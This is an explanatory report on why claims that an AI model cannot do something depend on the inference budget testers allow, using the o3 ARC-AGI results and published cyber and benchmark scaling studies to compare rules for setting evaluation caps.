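# How large an inference budget a test must allow before it can say what an AI model cannot do

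## Why a claim about what a model cannot do depends on its budget

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI companies and government institutes run these tests, often before a model's release, and companies rely on negative results to decide that they can release a model with ordinary precautions. But a model's score depends partly on how much computation the testers let it use on each task, and testers always set some limit. A negative result therefore shows only that the model could not do the task within that limit. Testers have no agreed rule for setting it.

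### Tokens, long runs and repeated attempts

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a million tokens is more text than *War and Peace*. The model produces its output one token at a time, and every token takes some computation. Developers call this stage inference, to distinguish it from training, the earlier process that produces the model. Inference compute, which many papers call test-time compute, is the computation a finished model uses while working on a task.

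For most of the past decade, companies made models more capable mainly by spending more on training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes newer gains from reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and solve harder problems when allowed to write more steps. Users usually don't see these steps in the answer, but OpenAI bills them as output, so a user can be billed for far more tokens than a one-line reply displays. Agents, which are models connected to tools such as a command line, use still more tokens because they run commands, read the results and try again.

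The developer sets a model's training compute once, but whoever runs the model can choose the inference budget, meaning how much inference compute it gets, for each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that a user might spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on an easy one, whereas scaling up training tenfold raises the cost of everything the model does. After the developer has finished testing, a user may set a much higher inference budget than the testers did.

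A tester can spend a large budget on one long run, in which the model plans, acts and corrects its mistakes, or on many separate attempts, each from a fresh start, of which only one has to succeed. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls these serial and parallel allocation. Separate attempts can turn a rare success into a likely one. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

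The same total budget can produce different results depending on how the tester divides it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI-led study, compared one deep run with ten shallower ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. It made little difference on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (62.5% against 65.3%). These figures count a task as solved if any attempt was right, which is a fair measure only where the user can recognise the right one. That is easy for an exploit, which either gives access to the machine or does not, and much harder for advice on a laboratory procedure.

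### Elicitation, thresholds and caps

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. According to research that AISI cites, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Several of them, such as having copies criticise one another, also use a lot of inference compute, so testers can't use them on a small budget.

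Testers do not always try to elicit a model's best performance. Under the guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies with ten members, outside testers need only elicit a level of performance relevant to what the test is meant to measure. Someone choosing a model for customer service may care about typical performance, but a claim that a model cannot help with a cyberattack has to be based on its best performance, since an attacker will look for that.

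Such statements matter because of frontier safety frameworks, which are AI developers' policies for handling dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Under a typical framework, if a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. To release a model without the extra safeguards, the company needs evidence that the model falls short of the threshold. This requires a ceiling claim, a statement that the model cannot do a task, or cannot exceed some score, under stated conditions.

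Evidence that a model cannot do a task comes from tests with a cap, which is the largest inference budget the evaluation allows before it stops the model and records a failure. Testers may set the cap in tokens, dollars, hours or number of turns. A recorded failure can mean that the model had stopped making progress or that it had run out of budget, and the failure rate alone does not show which. McFadyen and colleagues tracked the two separately. In the version of their tests that told the model whether each submission was right, 39% of failed runs on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, ended because the model ran out of tokens, even with a cap of 10 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, only about 1% of failed runs ended that way, and in nearly all the others the model had begun to repeat the same answer.

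### What a complete ceiling claim contains

Stated in full, a ceiling claim has five parts:

> Model M, with tools S, solves no more than share p of tasks T at budgets up to B per task.

S stands for the whole set-up, including the prompts, the software around the model and any feedback the model gets on its answers. B must cover the total for all attempts at a task. Otherwise a tester could report a cap of $10 per attempt while a user bought a thousand attempts.

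Write f(b) for the share of tasks the model solves when each task gets budget b. The ceiling claim then means that f(b) ≤ p for every b up to B. Under the scoring rule that McFadyen and colleagues use, a run counts as successful from the moment its first correct answer appears, so f can rise or stay level but never fall, and one measurement at B covers all the smaller budgets too. (Under other rules it can fall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.)

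The claim that model M, with tools S, cannot solve more than share p of the tasks is undefined until it includes a budget B. Without B, it could mean that the limit holds at *some* budget, which is true of every model because none solves anything at a budget of zero. It could also mean that the limit holds at *every* budget. No test can establish that by running the model, since every test stops somewhere, and for most tasks it is false anyway. A language model draws each token at random from a distribution that ordinarily gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any solution that can be written down. Neither reading can separate a dangerous model from a harmless one, because the first is true of every model and the second of almost none. People who say "cannot" have some budget between these extremes in mind. The glossary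 of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* already defines capabilities this way, as what a system can do "in specific conditions".

The score at the cap B is a measured result for budgets up to B. For larger budgets it is only a lower bound, because the model might do much better. AISI illustrates this with the capability curve, which plots a model's score against its inference budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is not the model's maximum. McFadyen and colleagues call such scores "budget-censored", borrowing a term from statistics. When a medical study ends after five years, researchers know only that the surviving patients lived longer than five years. Similarly, if a task is still unsolved at $1,000, we know only that this model needs more than $1,000 to solve it. The full cost could be $1,100 or more than anyone could afford.

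A claim about what a model cannot do can still be wrong even if it names the budget. A better prompt or tool might raise the score with the same budget, so the result at B is also a lower bound on what more skilful testers would find at B. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says more broadly that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

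### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests its models on 100 dangerous tasks and adds extra safeguards to any model that meets its capability threshold of 25 tasks solved. Its new model solves 2 tasks at a budget of $10 per task, and 8 more each time the budget rises tenfold.

| Budget per task | Tasks solved (invented) | Result against a threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|
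| $10 | 2 | below |
| $100 | 10 | below |
| $1,000 | 18 | below |
| $10,000 | 26 | reached |
| $100,000 | 34 | reached |
| $1 million | 42 | reached |
| $10 million | 50 | reached |

Over this range the number of tasks solved is 2 + 8 × log10(B/$10), which passes 25 at a budget of roughly $7,500. An evaluator with a cap of $1,000 therefore reports that the model is below the threshold, while one with a cap of $10,000 reports that the model has reached it. Both tested the same model on the same tasks with the same tools, and both measured correctly. The first report becomes wrong when somebody shortens it to "the model is below the threshold" and leaves out the $1,000 cap. An evaluator may choose the lower cap simply because it limits the cost of the full test to $100,000, rather than $1 million.

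Suppose a second hypothetical model matches the first at every budget up to $1,000 but solves no further tasks at any higher budget. A test capped at $1,000 cannot distinguish the two. Both were still gaining when the test stopped, so the evaluator has reason to suspect that 18 is too low, but cannot tell from the data which model will keep improving. In actual tests, some models were still improving at the largest budgets tested, while others had levelled off well before.

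### Four rules for choosing B

Evaluators could set the budget at a fixed sum of money, a fixed amount of computation, the point where performance plateaus, or the budget of a specified actor.

A fixed sum of money is the simplest budget to plan for. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) put the usual budget of safety evaluations at under $100, compared with the $10 million that a determined state could spend on inference. The invented model completes 10 tasks with the first sum and 50 with the second. The same sum buys more computation as prices fall, so a ceiling claim in dollars can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

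Testers can instead give every model the same amount of computation, usually counted in tokens. AISI for some time allowed 2.5 million tokens per task in its cyber tests and has since reported results at 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets, because otherwise a newer model may look better only because it was given more computation. This is a good reason to use the same budget for all models, but it does not establish how large that budget should be. The twentyfold difference between AISI's two budgets suggests that the choice can vary widely.

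Under the plateau rule, testers keep raising B until they reach the plateau, the part of a capability curve where more budget adds almost nothing. As a working definition, McFadyen and colleagues convert the gain from the last doubling of the budget into a gain per tenfold increase, and call remaining growth weak if the result is less than one percentage point. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" along similar lines, checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve have stopped getting harder. Testers using the plateau rule don't have to guess how much an attacker can spend. But a curve may flatten because of a time limit or a poor set-up even though the model could do more, and it may not flatten at any budget a tester can afford. In an earlier version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord observed that many techniques for using extra inference compute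 did hit plateaus, though OpenAI's o3 had already improved across a very wide range of budgets without reaching one. The invented model gains 8 points per tenfold increase all the way to $10 million, so the rule would give its testers no reason to stop before then.

The remaining rule bases B on a specified actor. Testers name a kind of attacker, or a deployer (anyone who runs the model for their own purposes), estimate what that actor could and would spend on one goal, and give the model that much. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their access to computing resources as well as in skill. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), already ties the resources for elicitation to those of the actors the developer is worried about. Brown, in the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, calls for frameworks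 that take account of realistic high-compute use. Ord argues that the relevant budget per task may be large, because a person seeking help with a weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks and can concentrate spending on them. The rule's answer depends on the actor. The invented model is below the threshold for someone who can spend $1,000 on a task and above it for a group that can spend $10,000, so a company using this rule has to name the actor and defend its estimate of what that actor would spend.

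## One model, two budgets and three prices: o3 on ARC-AGI

In December 2024 ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI visual puzzle test, ran an early version of OpenAI's o3 on two budgets. o3 fell short of an 85% mark on the smaller budget and passed it on one about 170 times larger. The puzzles are harmless, and the test had nothing to do with what an attacker might attempt or spend. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the token counts for both runs, and ARC Prize has since changed the price it puts on those tokens twice, so the case also shows what happens to a cap set in dollars.

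### The puzzles and the $10,000 limit

Each ARC-AGI task shows the solver a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) describes a puzzle that o3 failed but Willison could solve at a glance. The rule was to draw lines between the single blue squares, then colour any rectangle that a line crosses blue.

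The AI researcher François Chollet designed the tasks to measure how well a system handles something new, rather than what it has memorised. People find them easy. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and between them they solved every one. Among language models, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning models did better, and the best of them, o1-pro, scored about 50%, according to a list in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*.

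ARC Prize kept a public leaderboard that limited each entry to $10,000 of computation, which is $100 a task on a set of 100 tasks. Separately, it offered a Grand Prize for a score of 85%, open only to efficient, open-source systems.

### Six samples or 1,024

OpenAI asked ARC Prize to test o3 in two configurations, one with 6 samples (separate attempts) per task and one with 1,024. The main test used 100 "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize does not publish, and a second test used 400 public ones.

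| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score, 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens, all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Score, 400 public tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens, all 400 tasks | 111 million | 9.5 billion |

ARC Prize says the larger run used 172 times as much computation as the smaller one, which is close to the ratio of the token counts on the semi-private set. The larger run took only about 11 times as long, presumably because many samples ran in parallel, so a 15-minute cap on each task would have allowed both. The smaller budget is far below AISI's old token cap for cyber tests, and the larger one is slightly above its new cap.

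OpenAI had not explained how o3 used its samples. Chollet speculated that the system searched through many possible chains of reasoning, guided by a separate evaluator model. ARC-AGI allows only two guesses per puzzle, so the system had to pick its answers without help. The 87.5% score is therefore a stricter measure than the share of tasks on which at least one of 1,024 samples was right.

o3 had also trained on 75% of the public training set, a separate batch of ARC-AGI tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. That makes it hard to say how much of either score came from general ability. It doesn't explain the gap between the scores, since both runs used the same trained model.

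The gap is 11.8 points, or about 5.3 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. That is far above McFadyen and colleagues' cut-off for weak growth, so o3 was, on average, still improving well across this range. But with only two budgets tested, we can't tell whether the score climbed steadily or levelled off at, say, 100 samples. There is no evidence beyond 1,024 samples. ARC Prize said that performance improved with more computation "at least up to this level", and that o3 still failed about 9% of the public tasks, ones that people find straightforward.

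### Three prices for the same tokens

OpenAI had not yet put o3 on sale, so its tokens had no price and ARC Prize had to use a substitute. On the day of the announcement, Willison recorded a cost of $6,677 for the 111 million tokens of the 6-sample run on the public tasks, which implies a first price of about $60 per million. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, which works out at about $600 per million. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reprints an interview in which Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, called o1-pro "a closer comparison of true o3 cost" because of the amount of inference compute involved. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million.

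Multiplying the semi-private token counts by each price gives these costs:

| Price per million tokens | In use from | 6-sample run (per task) | 1,024-sample run (per task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| about $60 | December 2024 | $2,010 ($20) | $342,000 ($3,420) |
| about $600 | March 2025 | $20,100 ($201) | $3.42 million ($34,200) |
| $80 | December 2025 | $2,680 ($27) | $456,000 ($4,560) |

Published figures for the larger run at the March price vary. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think*, reported a rise from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced a harder version of the test, gives $20,000.

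Between December 2024 and December 2025, the calculated cost of the 6-sample run rose from a fifth of the $10,000 limit to twice the limit, then fell to about a quarter of it. Nobody reran the test, so the tokens, the answers and the 75.7% score stayed the same. If ARC Prize had applied its limit strictly at each price, the result would have qualified, then failed to qualify, then qualified again.

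Whether o3 stays within a cost limit also depends on which tasks the limit covers. Adding the 400 public tasks brings the 6-sample total to 144.5 million tokens, which cost about $8,700 at the first price and about $11,600 at the latest. If a $10,000 limit covered both sets together, o3 would have been within it in December 2024 but would exceed it now.

All three are retail prices for other models, not what the computation cost OpenAI. The o1-pro price may be a particularly poor guide to that cost. If OpenAI charged ten times as much for an o1-pro token because the model did extra work in parallel that customers never saw, applying that price to a token count that already includes every sample counts some of the work twice.

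The repricing also confused people about the leaderboard. ARC Prize had announced the 75.7% as first place on the public leaderboard. In spring 2025, Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that the 87.5% result had disappeared from the chart, which now carried a note that it included only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. That run was already about 34 times over the limit at the lowest of the three prices, so the new price did not explain its removal. The March price did push the 75.7% run over the limit, but ARC Prize seems to have kept that result. Knoop said that o3 stayed on the leaderboard with the label "preview" until OpenAI announced an official price.

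One row of ARC Prize's results table still appears to use the March price. The other three rows now use $80 per million tokens, but the 6-sample run on the public tasks is listed at $66,772, or about $600 per million. At $80 per million, it would cost $8,880. The listed costs make the larger public run look about 11 times as expensive as the 6-sample run, although it used about 86 times as many tokens.

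### Whether o3 had passed 85%

o3's best recorded score under the $10,000 limit was 75.7%, which was below the mark. Without the limit, it scored 87.5% and reached the mark.

Both answers are somewhat uncertain. The 6-sample run spent only $2,010 at the price of the time, so nobody tested o3 at the $10,000 limit. If the score rose by the same amount with every tenfold increase between the two budgets, the full $10,000 would have bought a score of about 79%, and o3 would have reached 85% at around 1.9 billion tokens. Those tokens would cost $115,000 at the first price, $1.15 million at the o1-pro price and $154,000 at the latest one. This is guesswork from two points, but it suggests that the answer would have changed somewhere in a wide range of budgets that nobody tested. The 87.5% score comes from only 100 tasks and has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so o3 could easily have scored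 just below 85% on another 100 tasks of the same difficulty.

Passing 85% did not win o3 the Grand Prize either. o3 was neither open-source nor cheap, and ARC Prize said it would continue the competition until a system that was both reached 85%. It then moved the competition to ARC-AGI-2. To win in 2025, entrants had to score 85% on hidden tasks within the computing limits of Kaggle, the website that hosts the contest. The best entrant reached 24% at $0.20 per task. In December 2026, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that four teams had passed 85%. The Grand Prize went to Yi-Chia Chen, whose system scored 91.25% (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

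A low cap suits what ARC Prize wants to measure. ARC Prize accepts that brute-force search could solve ARC-AGI given unlimited resources, but says in a statement quoted by The Decoder that intelligence means finding a solution "efficiently, not exhaustively". *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* also lists low consumption of computing resources among the test's aims, and criticizes the leading systems of 2024 for generating large numbers of candidate solutions. For someone interested in efficiency, 75.7% is the more informative score and the 1,024-sample run is close to cheating. Someone worried about misuse should give more weight to the 1,024-sample run, because an exploit found by exhaustive search works as well as one found efficiently, provided the attacker can pay for the search.

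### Whether o3 was worth paying for

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task to solve the puzzles. At the three successive prices, the 6-sample run cost about 4, 40 and 5 times as much. The 1,024-sample run cost at least about 680 times as much at every price. So the conclusion that o3 was uneconomical compared with a person holds at both budgets and all three prices, unlike the conclusion about the 85% mark. But how far o3 had to improve depends on the budget and price used. A fivefold gap might close within a year or so, and ARC Prize told readers to plan for models to become competitive with human work fairly soon. A fortyfold gap would probably take longer to close.

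The average cost per success (the total cost divided by the number of tasks solved) understates how expensive the harder puzzles were. At $80 per million tokens, it is about $35 for the 6-sample run and about $5,200 for the 1,024-sample run. But the extra spending of roughly $453,000 raised the score by only 11.8 tasks out of 100, or about $38,000 for each additional task. A customer might pay that for the answer to one particular hard puzzle but wouldn't pay it for each of a pile of ordinary ones.

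The price had a larger effect on the comparison with people on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder reported in March 2025 that a human panel solved every task at about $17 each, while o3 at its smaller budget cost about $200 per task and got 4% right. The $200 figure seems to be based on o1-pro's price. At $80 per million tokens, o3 would have cost about $27 per task, not much more than the human panel. But because it solved so few tasks, each correct answer would still have cost about $670, compared with about $17 for the panel.

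### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. On the same 100 semi-private tasks, the released model scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The earlier model, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview, had scored 75.7% with its smaller budget.

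The released o3 differed from o3-preview in both training and inference compute. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI tasks. It also told ARC Prize that customers could not get the level of inference compute that o3-preview had used. The scores alone cannot separate the effect of the smaller budget from that of the different model. Either way, customers using "o3" in 2025 could do much less than OpenAI had been able to do with o3-preview months earlier, and they could not have closed the gap by paying more for OpenAI's ordinary service. A test of the released product would therefore have underestimated what the company could do in-house.

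At the high reasoning setting, ARC Prize could not get a usable score. The model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, with 82% of those answers correct, and in most of the other cases it timed out or failed to respond. The score is about 30%, lower than at the low setting, if every missing answer counts as wrong, and about 93% if every one counts as right. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard and warned that 82% was probably too high, because the tasks the model answered first tended to be easier. At the medium setting it had counted missing answers as wrong, but only 7 were missing, so this could change the score by at most 7 points.

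### The same score for two cents

By the summer of 2026, a score like o3-preview's cost far less. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that this model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 89.0% on the semi-private tasks of the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, at $0.02 per task, or about $2 for all 100. o3-preview's 1,024-sample run had cost $456,000 at the latest price for a slightly lower score, so the cost fell by a factor of around 228,000 in under two years. The factor is 171,000 using the first price and 1.7 million using the o1-pro price.

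Falling token prices explain only a small part of this. If the newer model had used 57 million tokens per task, a cost of two cents would mean a price of less than a twentieth of a cent per million tokens, so it must have used far fewer. Some of the improvement may also come from familiarity with the test. ARC-AGI-1's public tasks have been available for years, and ARC Prize thought that even the released o3 had probably had some indirect exposure to them. The cause makes little difference to a cap set in dollars. A $10,000 limit kept the 87.5% result off the leaderboard in December 2024, and the same sum would now pay for about 5,000 runs that score higher.

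The o3 test also changed how ARC Prize reports results. Its earlier report on o1-preview, *OpenAI o1 results*, listed accuracy and minutes per task but no costs. With o3, ARC Prize began requiring a measure of efficiency with every reported score, and chose cost as a first approximation. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots score against cost per task and connects the points for one model at different reasoning levels, so readers can see part of a capability curve and choose their own cost cap. According to ARC Prize, these lines typically flatten as thinking time increases.

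More reasoning can, however, lower the total cost. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost less because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one. Changing the software around the model so that it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next raised the score even more, to 98.6% at maximum effort, for $17,332. All three runs cost more than $10,000, which the leaderboard page still gives as the limit for the systems it includes.

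## How far scores keep rising when the budget is raised

o3's two scores on ARC-AGI gave only two points on its capability curve. During 2026 testers published much fuller curves, mostly for hacking tasks. They gave a model one very large budget and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded, so a single run also showed what would have happened under every smaller cap.

### Hacking tasks at 50 million tokens

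In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, each raised the limits on some of their private hacking tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. A turn is one step in which the model writes something and usually runs a command. No model can take in 50 million tokens at once, so AISI used compaction, which replaces the older part of a run with a summary. Irregular did something similar.

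Models' success rates on AISI's tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Extra budget used to make much less difference. Earlier models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly just cost more. AISI dates the change to about November 2025 and found that recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times the budgets that testers typically allow.

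The individual runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token cap, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. Repeating the runs multiplies the cost, but the total is still modest by the standards of AI companies. At $10 a run, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

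AISI warned that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. It also could not say how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the software around them. All the tasks involved hacking.

### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues looked for the same effect in other fields. They ran six models, three successive ones each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They also included AISI's existing results from two hacking tests, for a total of twelve models and seven benchmarks. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

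On the five main benchmarks, each model had five runs at every task without feedback and five with it. Without feedback, the model received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. With feedback, it received a right-or-wrong result or, on HealthBench, a partial score. In both conditions it could submit up to 999 answers per run.

To measure the gain from a larger budget, the researchers first had to establish the usual budget. This was difficult because 42 of the 61 published sources they checked gave no token limit. Where a source limited time or turns instead, they estimated how many tokens their own models used within that limit. The table shows the average gain from the top of the usual range to the new cap. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

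| Benchmark | Top of usual range (tokens) | New cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

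TerminalBench gained little because its usual budget was already close to the new cap, but its score was still rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's. HealthBench gained almost nothing even with a budget more than 600 times as large.

How much scores rise depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI reported in July 2026 that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. That is compatible with the small gains in the table, because some published tests of these benchmarks allow the equivalent of less than 1 million tokens, and so would miss most of the improvement, while others allow many times more.

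The results behind these averages also vary widely between models, especially on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable because it comes from only 12 problems.

### The slope at the cap

In McFadyen and colleagues' plateau test, if y(b) is the score, in percentage points, at budget b, the slope at the cap is:

> g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

A model that scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 41% at 50 million has a slope of about 3.3 points per tenfold increase in budget, since log10(2) is about 0.30. At the cut-off for weak growth, g = 1, the last doubling adds about 0.3 points.

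By this test, all ten models that AISI ran on its capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. In these tasks, the model must break into a system or file and retrieve a hidden string. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, but on HealthBench all six had levelled off within the usual budget. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.

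A model needs only two extra successes to count as "still improving". Each model made five runs at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, or 355 runs in total, so one extra success adds 0.28 percentage points and gives a slope of 0.94, just under the cut-off, while two give a slope of 1.9. The result for the ten models therefore shows only that each had at least two extra successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens. That is enough to rule out calling 50 million tokens their limit, but some of the curves may have been nearly flat. AISI later found that the latest models scored higher still at budgets above 100 million tokens.

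With fewer tasks, the test becomes very coarse. On FrontierMath's 12 problems, a single late success in 60 runs gives a slope of 5.5, so a model's slope over the last doubling is either zero or far above the cut-off. Testers who use the rule to decide when to stop raising the budget need enough runs to detect a gain of 0.3 points.

### Why some curves rise and others stay flat

AISI's explanation is that more computation helps most where a model can check its own work. A model that tries an exploit quickly finds out whether it worked. If it didn't, the error message may help the model decide what to try next, and a larger budget allows more of these corrections. A model giving medical advice can write a second answer but has no comparable way to find out whether it is better than the first.

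Feedback can increase how much models gain from submitting more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with the same questions, models and caps, allowing extra submissions raised the success rate by 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gain was 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 with it. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on FrontierMath or TerminalBench, perhaps because the models could already test their work there by running code.

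So the larger gain on Humanity's Last Exam applies only to a user who can recognise a right answer. Even the 9.3 points depend on lenient scoring, which counted any right answer in a run. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. A small pilot suggested that using a language model to choose among the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

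The rules of a test can also produce a flat curve. McFadyen and colleagues' software stopped a run once another model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam and every run on HealthBench, where none used up its 10 million tokens. Most of the runs behind the flat line out to 10 million had stopped long before that point, so the line is weak evidence about what a model could do if it spent all those tokens.

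HealthBench scores did rise when the researchers split the same total budget into ten separate runs. Counting an answer as a success if it scored above the median, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%, the largest gain from splitting on any of the five benchmarks. The 78% depends on using the benchmark's physician-written marking scheme to pick the best run, and a patient would not have that scheme. But the result shows that the models could produce better answers than they gave in their single long runs.

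Splitting the budget across several runs helped less on tasks that need a long sequence of steps, raising success from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Ten runs began to outscore one long run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. SWE-Bench Pro required more than 23 million, because a run is wasted if it stops before the model has understood the software. Newer models also tended to gain less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of the six models did better with one long run. A tester who tries only one way of dividing the budget can therefore miss a good part of what a model can do, and can't know in advance which part.

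Time-outs and caps on turns have similar effects. Without compaction, some models in this study would have filled their context windows at 200,000 tokens, however large their official budget. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple set-up throughout, so they treat their scores as lower bounds.

### Time horizons

The percentage of tasks a model completes depends on which tasks the benchmark contains, so many testers describe progress in a less arbitrary unit, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled person takes. For its July 2026 results, AISI fitted a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and found the length at which the curve passed 80%.

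A time horizon depends on the token cap because a run that succeeds after 10 million tokens counts as a failure under a cap of 2.5 million. For the most capable models, AISI estimated a horizon of roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The longest tasks gain most from a higher cap because they need the most tokens. AISI examined 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. For each task it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and it found a power law:

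> tokens needed = c × (human time)^a

Here c is a constant, and AISI's estimates of the exponent a range from about 0.7 to 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. AISI's rough illustration is that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures are best read as loose orders of magnitude, because they rise much faster than the formula allows. Even with a = 1, an hour-long task should need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, rather than 1,000 times as many.

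The power law probably understates the budget that the longest tasks need. A task that no model solved within the cap has no successful run to plot, so the tasks that need the largest budgets tend to be missing from the data. The power law also describes the smallest budget that produced a success, whereas a time horizon requires success four times out of five. That may be why a twentyfold increase in budget lengthened the horizon only about sevenfold.

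The token budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. A company that tests at the smaller budget would underestimate its current model and expect the next one to reach a threshold later than it will.

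Newer models seem to gain more from large budgets mainly because they can solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. On the six benchmarks they analysed this way, newer models had greater reach on all six, were more reliable on five, and needed fewer tokens per solved task on only four. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

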